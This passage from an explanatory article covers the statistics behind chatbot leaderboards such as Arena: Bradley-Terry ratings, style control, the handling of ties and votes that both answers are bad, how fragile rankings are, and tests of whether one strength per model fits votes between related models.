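Arena's fit is more than a tally of wins. In logarithms, Bradley-Terry is a form of logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, so an analyst can add other influences on the vote:

log-odds of A over B = ln s_A − ln s_B + b_1 z_1 + b_2 z_2 + ...

Each z is a feature of the battle, such as the difference in length between the two answers, and each b is a number the fit estimates along with the strengths.

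LMSYS (2024) introduced the first four of these features in August 2024 as "style control". They were the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. Without them, a model could gain rating points because voters like long, heavily formatted answers. The fit can separate the effect of length from a model's strength only because each model's answers vary in length; otherwise, the model's fitted strength would include that effect.

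With style control, a rating gap predicts how voters would choose between two answers in the same style. Suppose two models are 7 points apart after this correction, and the stronger one's usual formatting is worth another 35 points against this rival. The stronger model has a 51% chance of winning if the answers share a style. If both models answer in their usual styles, the gap is 42 points and the chance is 56%. If some answers are longer because they contain more useful material, the correction treats part of their quality as an effect of length, even though voters were right to reward it.

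Not every leaderboard applies the correction by default. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search leaderboard went back to ordinary Bradley-Terry in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat.

A second addition is reweighting, which corrects for the uneven spread of battles. Since July 2025 Arena has used an improved scheme that weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often battles of that kind occur. If Bradley-Terry described every pair perfectly, the weights would not change the ratings that the fit approaches as votes accumulate. They matter because the results do not match the model exactly, so the fit is a compromise between pairs. In the three-model example, suppose A and C had met 900 times instead of 100, with A still winning 75%. Without weights, the fit would move towards that pair's result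 and predict 74.6% for A over C and 63.2% for each neighbouring pair. Weights that count the three pairs equally restore the earlier 72.9% and 62.1%. Arena acknowledges that reweighting makes the intervals wider.

The July 2025 update also replaced the bootstrap with a formula for the intervals. The formula takes the weights into account and relies on the central limit theorem, by which the errors of an estimate based on many votes approximately follow a normal distribution. Arena found that the two methods gave very similar intervals. The formula needs one fit instead of hundreds, and with other changes it makes Arena-Rank more than 30 times as fast as the previous code. LMArena provides an example of about a dozen lines of code that downloads a public set of Arena votes, fits the basic model and prints the top ten ratings with their intervals.

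The most recent additions, from May 2026, are terms for two voting biases in the fits for Arena's text, vision, search and document leaderboards. Arena had begun turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a person talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. In these battles, people favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models made by the same company as the model they had been talking to. The company bias is more serious for the ratings because it always favours the makers of popular chatbots, whereas the position bias helps and hurts each model equally often if Arena places models on the left and right at random.

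With these corrections, a converted rating gives the win probability, counting a tie as half a win, for two answers of equal length and similar formatting to a prompt from Arena's own mix, where neither answer gains from its position or its maker. The prompt mix also changes, and Arena says that battles from direct chats contain longer and harder prompts and more coding. The probability is an average over many people and tasks, so it may be a poor guide to one company's customers or to a pair of closely related models.

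### How few votes can change a rank

Huang and colleagues tested how much a leaderboard depends on a few votes. For each vote, they estimated how much removing it would change the gap between two models. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings to confirm that the order had changed.

Huang and colleagues needed to remove only two of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena to change the top-ranked model. The top two models were both preview versions of GPT-4. Both removed votes were losses by one of these models to much weaker ones, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five, and removing one changed which were in the top ten. When the researchers ranked models by whether their intervals overlapped, as Arena did, they had to remove 29 votes to change the set of models in first place.

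This is a worst case, because the method searches for the most damaging votes. When Huang and colleagues removed votes at random, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials with 1% of the votes (about 575) removed, and in 97 of 100 with 0.1% removed. In the other arenas and sports records they tested, removing 1% at random never changed the leader.

The ranking was fragile mainly because the top models were so close. After Huang and colleagues removed every battle involving the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 votes to change the leader. In basketball, too, removing just 17 of 109,892 NBA games was enough to change the top team. The most robust dataset was MT-Bench, in which experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

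These results are much less alarming for win probabilities than for ranks. Suppose a leading model has won about 70% of its 2,000 battles. Removing two losses in battles that it had a 90% chance of winning raises its rating by roughly 0.7 points. If it was 0.3 points behind its closest rival, it moves 0.4 points ahead and into first place, but its chance of beating that rival rises by only about 0.1 percentage points, from just under 50% to just over.

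Arena's November list had many gaps of this kind. Claude Opus 5.5, in fifth place, had 1,507 points, and Claude Opus 4.7, in tenth, had 1,501. This five-place difference therefore corresponded to a win probability of 50.9% for Opus 5.5.

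## Handling ties and votes that both answers are bad

Many voters choose neither answer, so the 50.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 is not the share of all votes it would win. In the public Chatbot Arena log that Chen and colleagues analysed, 18.7% of nearly 1.8 million battles ended in a tie and 17.0% in a vote that both answers were bad. Bradley-Terry and the ordinary Tullock function assign no probability to either outcome. An analyst can drop these votes, count each one as half a win for both chatbots, or extend the model to give them their own probability.

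### How Arena counts them

In Arena's 2024 methods paper, a tie counts as half a win for each side. According to Huang and colleagues, the fit does this by counting each tie as one win and one loss, and giving each vote for one of the two answers twice the weight of that win or that loss.

Votes that both answers are bad originally had the same effect as ties. *Human level representation?*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, quotes code that gives both kinds of vote a score of 0.5. One user there suggested counting a both-bad vote as a loss to an imaginary perfect AI instead.

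Arena's FAQ does not state its current rule, but the evidence suggests that it still counts a tie or a both-bad vote as half a win. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a separate arena with ratings fitted "as on Arena.ai's leaderboard", and it counts both kinds of vote as one half. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) also labels half wins as Arena's rule. The open-source code that LMArena released has no separate tie model.

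The one exception is battles that Arena creates from direct chats, where a user who prefers neither answer can skip the vote and Arena discards the skip. Since May 2026, the ratings have therefore combined ordinary battles, where a vote without a winner pulls the two models' ratings closer together, with direct-chat battles, where a skip has no effect.

### What a percentage means under each rule

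Let E be a model's win probability with every vote without a winner counted as half a win, and let t be the share of such votes. Then

outright wins = E − t/2

outright losses = 1 − E − t/2

share of decisive votes won = (E − t/2) / (1 − t)

The November ratings gave Gemini 4 Carbon an E of 62.8% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. What this means for users depends on t, which the ratings do not reveal:

| Votes without a winner | Carbon wins | Carbon loses | Carbon's share of decisive votes |
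|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.8% | 37.2% | 62.8% |
| 20% | 52.8% | 27.2% | 66.0% |
| 35.7% | 45.0% | 19.4% | 69.9% |
| 50% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 75.6% |

The third row uses the average share of votes without a winner from Chen and colleagues' data. If that share applied to this pair, people would prefer Carbon's answer outright in less than half of all votes, but in 69.9% of the votes that had a winner. That 69.9% corresponds to a gap of 146 rating points, compared with 91 points when votes without a winner count as half wins.

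We can estimate t for a pair by comparing Arena's tables with and without ties. In mid-November, Carbon's win probability against Granite 4.1 8B was 78.2% with ties and 84.8% without them. This gives 1 − t = (0.782 − 0.5)/(0.848 − 0.5), so t is about 19%. The estimate is rough because each table comes from a fit to all the models, and it assumes that the table without ties also leaves out both-bad votes. The direct-chat battles may be one reason the estimate is well below 35.7%.

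The choice of rule affects the order of the models much less. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.999 between their main ratings and ratings computed without any ties.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* instead codes a tie as 0.5 and a both-bad vote as 0, the same as a loss. In the 35.7% example, with ties and both-bad votes at their average shares, Carbon would score 54.3% and DeepSeek 28.7%. These add up to 83% because a both-bad vote counts as 0 for both models.

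The tie rule also affects whether votes follow the product rule. Suppose that A wins 75% of decisive votes against B, B wins 75% against C, and A wins 90% against C, as Bradley-Terry requires. If 35.7% of each pair's votes have no winner, counting those votes as half wins changes the figures to 66.1%, 66.1% and 75.7%. From the two 66.1% figures, the product rule would predict 79.1% for A against C. The choice of tie rule can therefore change the result of a Bradley-Terry test and the estimate of how lopsided the votes between related models are.

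### Two statistical models of ties

Statisticians have modelled ties since at least the 1960s. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed in 1967 that a judge declares a tie when the difference between two impressions is too small to notice. With a threshold added to the logistic model, the probabilities are

P(i wins) = s_i / (s_i + ν s_j)

P(j wins) = s_j / (ν s_i + s_j)

and the rest is the probability of a tie. The number ν is at least 1, and ν = 1 gives Bradley-Terry. Each model has to win as if its opponent were ν times as strong. In an even match the tie share is (ν − 1)/(ν + 1), so a share of 35.7% requires ν of about 2.11, equivalent to giving each opponent a bonus of 130 rating points.

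Roger Davidson's 1970 model treats a tie as a third option with a weight of its own. A win for i, a win for j and a tie have probabilities in the proportion

s_i : s_j : d √(s_i s_j)

where a larger d means more ties. The odds of a win for i over a win for j are exactly s_i/s_j, so the decisive votes follow Bradley-Terry. In Rao and Kupper's model they do not, except when ν = 1. If i is three times as strong as j and ν is 2.11, i wins 81% of the decisive votes, compared with 75% in Davidson's model. A strength from one model is therefore not interchangeable with a strength from the other.

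Both models predict fewer ties as a match becomes more lopsided, but the decline is slow at first. The following figures set the tie share in an even match to 35.7% in both:

| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | Ties, Rao and Kupper | Ties, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| 70% | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| 90% | 19.9% | 25.0% |

When d = 2 in Davidson's model, half the votes in an even match are ties, and counting ties as half wins and dropping them are both consistent with Bradley-Terry. Dropping them makes every rating gap exactly twice as large as counting them as half wins does.

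### Contests that can end in a draw

In contest theory, a draw means that no contestant wins the prize. Jia and colleagues describe two ways to model draws. One is Hao Jia's 2009 model, which starts from the same noisy performances as his derivation of the Tullock function but requires the winner to be ahead by more than a threshold.

Suppose that i wins only if its performance is more than k times j's. In the earlier derivation, j's performance had to be below y. Now it has to be below y/k, which has probability exp(−k^r s_j y^(−r)). The only change is that k^r s_j replaces s_j, so the integral gives

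P(i wins) = s_i / (s_i + c s_j), with c = k^r

In Jia's formula, f_i is the strength s_i, and c is greater than 1. This is Rao and Kupper's formula with ν = c. The two agree because requiring one performance to be k times another means requiring their logarithms to differ by ln k, and the noise in those logarithms produces the logistic model. Votes can determine c but not k and r separately. A c of 2.11 could mean k = 2.11 with r = 1, or k = 1.45 with r = 2.

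Pavlo Blavatskyy's 2010 version adds a constant to the denominator:

P(i wins) = s_i / (1 + s_i + s_j)

P(draw) = 1 / (1 + s_i + s_j)

Jia and colleagues suggest thinking of the 1 as a third contestant, "Nature", whose effort never changes. The odds between i and j are still s_i/s_j, but unlike in Bradley-Terry, the size of the strengths also matters, because scaling up both strengths makes draws less likely. Strengths of 3 and 1 give 60% wins, 20% losses and 20% draws, while strengths of 300 and 100 give 74.8%, 24.9% and 0.2%.

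With this model, votes on 427 chatbots can determine all 427 strengths without an arbitrary anchor. Replacing the 1 with another positive constant would only rescale the strengths. The exponent r is still arbitrary unless effort is measured. In that case, the function is no longer homogeneous, since doubling everyone's effort makes a draw less likely. Jia and colleagues give patent races as a natural application of this formula.

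The formula describes ordinary ties between chatbots poorly. It predicts that two excellent models would almost never tie, even when both correctly answer a simple question. A probability that falls as the models improve is much more plausible for votes that both answers are bad.

### A separate probability for two bad answers

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, put a threshold and a constant into the same model:

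P(A wins) = s_A / (s_A + ν s_B + 1)

P(both bad) = 1 / (s_A + s_B + 1)

The formula for B is the same with the strengths swapped, and the remaining probability is that of an ordinary tie. The constant represents an imaginary "bad" model with a strength of 1.

For an even match with 18.7% ties and 17.0% both-bad votes, each strength must be about 2.44 and ν about 1.70. If both strengths double, the both-bad share falls to 9.3% and the tie share rises to 21.9%. The model can thus distinguish a contest between two good chatbots from one between two poor ones, unlike any fit based only on relative strength.

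This interpretation requires voters to keep the same standard. Chen and colleagues model the standard as a threshold, and a voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls below it. This mechanism is also one way to understand the serial contest function. If the threshold had stayed fixed, the share of both-bad votes should have fallen as models improved. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the average rating of the models in Arena's battles rose by 245 points, but the share of both-bad votes went from 19.4% to 20.6%.

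To compare this with the prediction of Frick and colleagues' formula, we assume for simplicity that every battle is between two average models and that Elo ratings measure their strengths. A gain of 245 points multiplies each strength by 4.1, so the both-bad share should have fallen from 19.4% to about 5.5%. The imaginary bad model would have to gain about 260 points over the same period to produce the actual share of 20.6%.

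The rise in both-bad votes on unchanged pairs, which averaged 1.71 percentage points a month, also suggests a higher standard. The share of ties hardly changed. In fourteen pairs that people judged often in both years, the both-bad share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Harder prompts do not seem to explain the rise, because it was still 1.57 points a month after Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, content, difficulty and length of the conversations. Comparing votes by the same voter on the same pair gave a rise of 2.30 points a month, although only 1,292 voter identifiers contributed to that estimate.

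Counting ties and both-bad votes as half a win for each model can make two models appear to converge when people's preferences between them have not changed. Suppose ties stay at 19% of all votes and the stronger model keeps winning two thirds of the decisive votes. If both-bad votes rise from 15.5% to 23.3% of all votes, the rating gap shrinks from 77 to 68 points. If ties and both-bad votes are excluded, the gap stays at 120 points.

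A both-bad share should therefore be reported with its date or corrected for changing standards. Chen and colleagues tested a correction based on fixed models. For each model, they estimated the month-by-month drift from battles that did not involve it, then subtracted that drift from the model's own results. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### How well tie models fit Arena votes

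*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 versions of the Bradley-Terry, Rao-Kupper and Davidson models on 1,374,996 Arena votes covering 129 chatbots and 3,455 pairs. Ties made up 20.4% of the votes. This suggests that the data left out both-bad votes, because ties make up a similar share, 22.5%, of Chen and colleagues' log once those votes are removed.

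The original Rao-Kupper and Davidson models had errors above 10% on tie outcomes. Both use a single tie parameter for every pair, so they assume that two equally close matches have the same share of ties. Ameli and colleagues replaced ln ν with a separate value for each pair:

ln ν_ij = g_i · φ_j + g_j · φ_i

Here g_i is a list of numbers that the fit estimates for model i, φ_i is a list fixed in advance, and the dot means multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results. Each model can therefore have its own tendency to tie, and that tendency can vary with the opponent. Ameli and colleagues report that this reduced errors on ties by two orders of magnitude, with comparable improvements for wins and losses.

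The improvement shows that one tie parameter is not enough, but its size is less impressive given how many parameters the model has. The version that Ameli and colleagues used to display their results has 20 tie parameters per chatbot, or 2,580 in total, to describe the ties of 3,455 pairs. A model this flexible should match the votes used to fit it. Predicting new votes is a harder test, and Bakshi and colleagues describe Ameli and colleagues' results on that test as mixed across metrics.

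The treatment of ties affected the rankings much less. The top chatbots stayed in similar positions across the models, and the largest differences in rank came from whether a model allowed for correlations between chatbots' performances. Tie parameters are mainly useful for predicting how often users will have no preference.

### Whether a draw means that two models are equal

Counting a draw as half a win treats it as evidence that two models are close in strength. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, argue that a draw more often reflects the prompt. If a question is very easy or has a single correct answer, a weak model may do as well as a strong one.

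In their first experiment, Tang and colleagues replayed three sets of Arena battles in order: 106,000 between text models, 24,000 between search models and 30,000 between models that can interpret images. Four rating systems predicted each result, including draws, and then updated the ratings. Each system was run both with and without updates after draws. Skipping the updates after draws improved accuracy by an average of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for an online version of Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. These are relative gains; for example, Bradley-Terry's accuracy on the search battles rose from 46.28% to 47.29%. Omitting the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the benefit did not come simply from using fewer votes.

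In the second experiment, GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between two models' ratings had almost no effect, except that draws were slightly less common (0.89 to 0.96 times as likely) in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps.

The first experiment supports dropping ties when the aim is to predict winners. The flat relationship between tie rates and rating gaps is weaker evidence than it seems, because the standard tie models also predict a nearly flat one. In Davidson's model, ties fall only from 35.7% to 33.7% as the stronger model's share of decisive votes rises from 50% to 70%.

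Other Arena data do show more ties between closely matched models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs with at least 200 decisive votes and found a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the margin of victory. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for the closest pairs. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes without a winner were also more common between related models. They made up 44% of votes for two versions of the same model and 43% for two sizes from the same generation, compared with 35% for unrelated models. The difference remained in most comparisons of pairs with similar rating gaps.

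Both-bad votes are a more basic problem for Tang and colleagues' explanation. Draws made up 30–40% of their data, about the same share as ties and both-bad votes combined in Chen and colleagues' log, so the draws probably include both. In that log, nearly half the votes without a winner were both-bad, which we would not expect for prompts that any model can answer. If hard prompts produce fewer ties but more both-bad votes, the two effects could cancel out, which might explain why Tang and colleagues found no clear effect of difficulty beyond the easiest prompts.

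Votes also depend on the judge's standard. Even on easy English prompts with a single question and answer, Chen and colleagues found that both-bad votes on unchanged pairs rose by 1.30 percentage points a month. A draw can therefore come from an easy prompt, similar answers or a demanding voter. Frick and colleagues' model can capture some of this because it estimates the strengths and the tie parameter separately for each prompt. It can give an easy prompt a high ν and high strengths, which produce many ties, and a hard prompt low strengths, which produce many both-bad votes.

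## Testing whether one strength per model fits human votes

Bradley-Terry and the Tullock function give the same odds for every pair, so if one fails to match the votes, the other fails equally. Both assume that one number per model is enough to predict every match, which requires the product rule to hold. Arena votes follow that rule closely for most pairs but depart from it for closely related models, such as a new version of a chatbot and the version it replaces.

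### Direct and indirect odds

We can estimate the odds between two models directly, from the battles between them, or indirectly, by applying the product rule to their results against the same opponents. Under Bradley-Terry, the two estimates should differ only by chance.

Bakshi and colleagues compared direct and indirect log-odds in a public log of almost 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Across all pairs with at least three common opponents, they measured how steeply the direct log-odds rose with the indirect log-odds. The two estimates use separate votes. A slope of 1 means the product rule holds on average, and a higher slope means direct battles are more lopsided than the indirect results imply.

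The slope was 1.28 for two versions of the same model, 1.23 for two sizes from the same generation, 1.10 for other models from the same lab, and 0.99 for unrelated models. Bakshi and colleagues assigned these labels from public names and model cards before looking at any votes.

Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the 8-billion-parameter version, but their results against other models imply only 60.3%. The direct odds are 1.83 to 1 and the indirect odds 1.52 to 1. The corresponding log-odds are 0.606 and 0.418, so the direct log-odds are 1.45 times as large. On the Elo scale, the direct gap is 105 points and the indirect gap is 73. The direct percentage has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference of 4.4 percentage points.

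### The decisiveness multiplier

To measure the effect across all pairs, Bakshi and colleagues added a decisiveness multiplier k to the model:

log-odds of i over j = k_ij × ln(s_i/s_j)

Unrelated pairs have k = 1, and each type of relation has its own k. With k = 1.37, a predicted win probability of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. The fit estimates the strengths and the multipliers together. The main fit dropped ties and used the 2,650 pairs with at least 50 decisive votes, a total of 1.14 million votes. Bakshi and colleagues then repeated it on a smaller Arena release of 135,634 votes on 53 newer models, from April to July 2025:

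| Relation | k, 2023–24 votes | 95% interval | k, 2025 votes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.23 | 0.97 to 2.37 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.21 | 1.01 to 1.45 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.16 | 1.00 to 1.34 |

The older votes are strong evidence of an effect, although that evidence comes from only 17 pairs of versions and 49 pairs of sizes. The 2025 evidence is weaker because that release has about a thirteenth as many votes. Each 2025 interval reaches or nearly reaches 1, but a joint test of the three multipliers, on a slightly larger set of pairs, still rejects plain Bradley-Terry (p = 0.004).

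The multipliers are averages. Multiplying Llama 3's indirect odds by 1.26, the multiplier for sizes, gives the 70B model a 62.9% chance of winning, which accounts for a little over half the discrepancy.

In contest terms, k changes the exponent. If x_i and x_j are the efforts, the odds become

(x_i/x_j)^(k_ij r)

With r = 1, the exponent is 1.26 for a battle between the two Llamas and 1 for a battle between either of them and an unrelated model. No single r can produce both exponents. Choosing different efforts doesn't help, because any set of efforts with one r is another set of Bradley-Terry strengths. Exponents that vary by pair also leave the formula incomplete for three contestants, since the 70B model's effort would need one exponent against the other Llama and another against the unrelated model.

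One possible reason for the higher exponent is shared noise. The derivations of the Tullock function from random performance assume that each contestant's luck is independent. Two versions of a chatbot may misread the same prompt in the same way, and a shared mistake cancels out when a voter compares their answers. The vote then depends on the few details that differ. If the noise is normally distributed and has the same variance for every model, a correlation of ρ between two siblings gives

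k = √[(1 − ρ_0)/(1 − ρ)]

where ρ_0 is the correlation between unrelated models. With ρ_0 = 0, the multipliers of 1.37, 1.26 and 1.12 correspond to correlations of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20.

### Timing, ties and wording

Arena often tests a new model heavily just after launch, so changes over time might have produced the effect. When Bakshi and colleagues gave every model a separate strength for each week, the multiplier for versions was still 1.36. Dropping each model's first four weeks raised it to 1.64. Unrelated models launched within 14 days of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, which suggests a shared launch date is not the cause. When the team reweighted the votes so that related and unrelated pairs had the same mix of prompts, the multiplier for versions was still 1.37.

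The treatment of ties has a larger effect:

| Tie rule, 2023–24 votes | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties and both-bad votes dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Davidson's model, ordinary ties only | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Davidson's model, all votes without a winner | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Each vote without a winner as half a win | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

Counting votes without a winner as half wins shrinks the effect because related models have more of these votes. To illustrate roughly, suppose the two Llamas have no winner in 43% of their votes, the average for two sizes. A 64.7% share of their decisive votes then becomes 58.4% with half wins. For an unrelated pair with the usual 35% of votes without a winner, a 60.3% share becomes 56.7%. The ratio of the two pairs' log-odds falls from 1.45 to 1.26. The bottom row is therefore the better starting point for correcting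 Arena's published ratings, which appear to use half wins.

The effect is also related to how similarly two models write. Bakshi and colleagues measured wording similarity by how much distinctive vocabulary two answers shared. Pairs of versions of the same model scored 2.4 to 3.0 standard deviations above the average pair. In the 2025 votes, each standard deviation of similarity multiplied k by 1.12, and once the fit included wording similarity, the family labels added almost nothing.

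In an overlapping set of votes from summer 2024, similar formatting predicted k better than similar wording did, and the family labels still added information. In both sets, similarity of meaning predicted k less well than these surface features did. These results don't prove that similar wording causes decisive votes, because models from one family resemble each other in many ways.

### Calibration on new votes

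A model can match old votes and still predict new ones badly. To check for this, the analyst takes votes that were not used in the fit, converts each predicted win probability into log-odds, and finds the multiple of these log-odds that best matches the results. This multiple is the calibration slope. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too close to 50%.

Bakshi and colleagues held back a random fifth of the older votes. On battles between related models, plain Bradley-Terry had a slope of 1.09, with a 95% interval of 1.06 to 1.14. Adding the multipliers reduced it to 1.04 (1.00 to 1.08). The plain Bradley-Terry slope is lower than the multipliers for versions and sizes, partly because most related pairs were different generations from one lab, which have the smallest k, and partly because battles between related models help determine the ratings.

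A slope of 1.09 is a modest error. A typical gap between related models is about half a unit of log-odds, which implies a win probability of 62.2%. Increasing the log-odds by 9% raises that to 63.3%.

### Held-out log loss

Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model assigned to what happened. A prediction of 50% has a loss of 0.693, and a confident wrong prediction has a much higher loss. On new votes with ties included, the plain model's average loss was about 1.05.

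Bakshi and colleagues' correction adds a decisiveness multiplier and a tie multiplier for each type of relation, six parameters in all. It reduced the average loss by 0.96 thousandths over all votes and by 6.6 thousandths on votes between related models. The tie multipliers alone gave 6.3 of the 6.6, so most of the gain came from predicting ties. In a test of predicting only the winners of decisive votes, the decisiveness multipliers improved predictions for related models by 0.29 thousandths. On votes cast after those used for the fit, that improvement was too small to detect.

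These numbers are small partly because individual votes are so unpredictable. For the two Llamas, predicting 60.3% when the true figure is 64.7% adds 4.1 thousandths to the expected log loss per vote, but even a perfect forecast would have a loss of about 649 thousandths. An error that matters to someone choosing between the two models can therefore barely change the average log loss.

Giving the model more freedom did not help. Ameli and colleagues had already let the noise in a comparison vary from pair to pair, an early form of k. Their model has to estimate from the votes which pairs are unusually decisive. In Bakshi and colleagues' tests, such models gained at most 0.2 thousandths overall and did worse than plain Bradley-Terry on pairs absent from their training data. Information about which chatbots were related was useful, since adding the six family parameters to Ameli and colleagues'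 model raised its gain on random older votes to 1.00.

The correction is less reliable for newer models. When Bakshi and colleagues estimated the multipliers on older votes and applied them unchanged to newer releases, the slopes fell to between 0.88 and 0.95, so the corrected predictions were too lopsided. A single multiplier of about 1.1 for all related pairs would have fitted the newer votes best.

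The correction hardly changes the leaderboard. On the older log, it moved ratings by 2.2 points on average and by no more than 8 for any model. The rank correlation between the corrected and plain ratings was 0.9999, and no two siblings swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so those votes largely determine the ratings.

### Cycles

The tests so far require knowing which models are related. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, used a more general test that checks for inconsistencies around closed loops of models. One strength per model can reproduce a set of odds exactly if and only if the log-odds around every loop sum to zero.

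In the earlier example with three invented models, the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A are 0.405, 0.405 and −1.099, which sum to −0.288. With equal numbers of votes per pair, we can divide this discrepancy equally among the three steps, at −0.096 each. Removing it leaves log-odds of 0.501 for A over B, 0.501 for B over C and 1.003 for A over C, which obey the product rule and are close to the maximum-likelihood values of 0.494, 0.494 and 0.988. The part we removed is the cyclic part, and it makes up 1.8% of the total sum of squares.

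Votes can have a cyclic part even when there is no cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) describes three levels of consistency. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time. Weak transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time. Moderate transitivity requires A's win probability against C to be at least the smaller of the other two probabilities, and strong transitivity requires it to be at least the larger. The invented votes satisfy all three conditions even though they break the product rule.

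Bradley-Terry can put two models in the wrong order even when the votes contain a clear ranking. In an example from Xing with 100 battles per pair, A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, and B beats C by 73 to 27. B therefore has 118 wins in total, while A has 110. Since the fit reproduces total wins, it ranks B first and gives B about a 53% chance of beating A. These votes satisfy moderate but not strong transitivity.

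Xing started with 57,477 Chatbot Arena battles, dropped the ties, and kept connected pairs with at least 100 decisive votes. That left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The cyclic share was 4.2%. Sampling error alone produces some cyclic share, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from a fitted Bradley-Terry model. The simulated shares averaged 2.5%, and few were as large as the real one (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test gave almost the same result, with a statistic of 70.6 on 43 degrees of freedom (p = 0.007).

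The evidence depends on how ties are counted. Counting them as half wins raised the p-value to 0.06, and the result became clearly insignificant when Xing also included pairs with few decisive votes. The misfit is also small. After allowing for sampling error, Xing estimates that it adds 0.0013 bits per vote to the log loss, or about 0.9 thousandths in the units used above.

### Limited attention or easier comparison

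Xing attributes the cycles to voters paying more attention to some comparisons than to others. In this account, the log-odds equal the difference in value a fully attentive judge would see, multiplied by an attention factor, plus any default preference. A large but hard-to-notice difference can then produce a vote share near 50%, which Bradley-Terry represents as a small difference in strength.

The attention factor has the same role as k, so Bakshi and colleagues' results are relevant to this explanation. If near-copies are hard to tell apart, voters should judge them less decisively and k should be below 1, but Bakshi and colleagues found the opposite.

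Dropping ties might explain part of the conflict, because voters who see no difference can choose a tie, which leaves the voters who noticed one. But k was still 1.21 for versions in a fit of Davidson's model that included every vote without a winner.

Alternatively, similarity may make differences easier to notice. Two paragraphs that differ only in one wrong date are easy to compare, while an essay and a list may be hard to compare even if one is much better. Bakshi and colleagues also found less decisive votes when answers differed greatly in length, which fits this idea. The attention account could still hold in this form, but near-copies would need a high attention factor.

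Xing proves that many combinations of value, attention and default preference produce the same vote shares, so votes alone cannot show which combination is correct. Response times might help, because they could distinguish a quick judgement that two answers are equal from a long search for a difference.

### The shape of the curve

The logistic curve that turns a rating gap into a win probability may also cause misfit. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) keeps one rating per model but learns the curve from the data. The curve must never fall as the gap grows, and the two models' win probabilities must add up to one.

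The method starts with ordinary ratings and sorts the pairs by rating gap. Wherever a larger gap has a lower win rate than a smaller one, it averages the neighbouring win rates. For example, if gaps of 10, 20 and 30 points have win rates of 52%, 58% and 55%, the last two both become 56.5%. The method joins these values with straight lines to form the new curve. It then adjusts the ratings to fit the curve and can repeat both steps.

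Yamasaki first tested the learned curve on simulated matches that followed a curve other than the logistic. It usually improved predictions when there were many players or many matches. It also helped with very little data, but probably because ordinary Bradley-Terry produced extreme ratings there. One update of the curve was usually enough, and too many updates made predictions worse.

The real data came from sport. For the 2024/25 Premier League season and the 2025 Major League Baseball season, the learned curve improved predictions only when the fit used a small share of the pairs. For the 2025 men's tennis tour, with 457 players, it helped over a wider range of shares. Yamasaki suggests that the logistic curve may be wrong for tennis but notes that this is hard to verify. The learned curve can give an event zero probability, which makes the log loss infinite if the event happens.

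Yamasaki did not fit any arena votes, and two of Bakshi and colleagues' results suggest that a new curve would not solve the problem with fitting them. First, the log-odds for unrelated models add up almost as the logistic curve requires, with a slope of 0.99. Second, related models tend to have smaller gaps, but almost all of the difference between related and unrelated pairs remained when Bakshi and colleagues compared pairs with similar gaps. Any single curve gives the same win probability to every pair with the same gap, whether or not the models are related.

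### Different prompts and different voters

Even if Bradley-Terry were exactly right for every prompt, it could fail after we average over prompts. Suppose half of all prompts ask for code and half ask for poetry. Models A and A′ are siblings that are good at code and poor at poetry, and B is unrelated:

| Prompt | Strength of A | Strength of A′ | Strength of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 6 | 3 | 1 |
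| Poetry | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

A is twice as strong as A′ on both kinds of prompt, so it wins 66.7% of their battles. Against B, A wins 85.7% on code and 40% on poetry, an average of 62.9%. A′ wins 75% and 25%, an average of 50%. Since A′ is even with B, the product rule gives A the same 62.9% chance against A′. The direct result is more lopsided, with k of about 1.32, even though no voter has been inconsistent. Averaging brings the results against B closer to even because both siblings do well on code and badly on poetry, but it doesn't affect the battle between the siblings, where A has the same advantage on both.

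The same calculation works if we replace code and poetry with two groups of voters, such as people who like long answers and people who like short ones.

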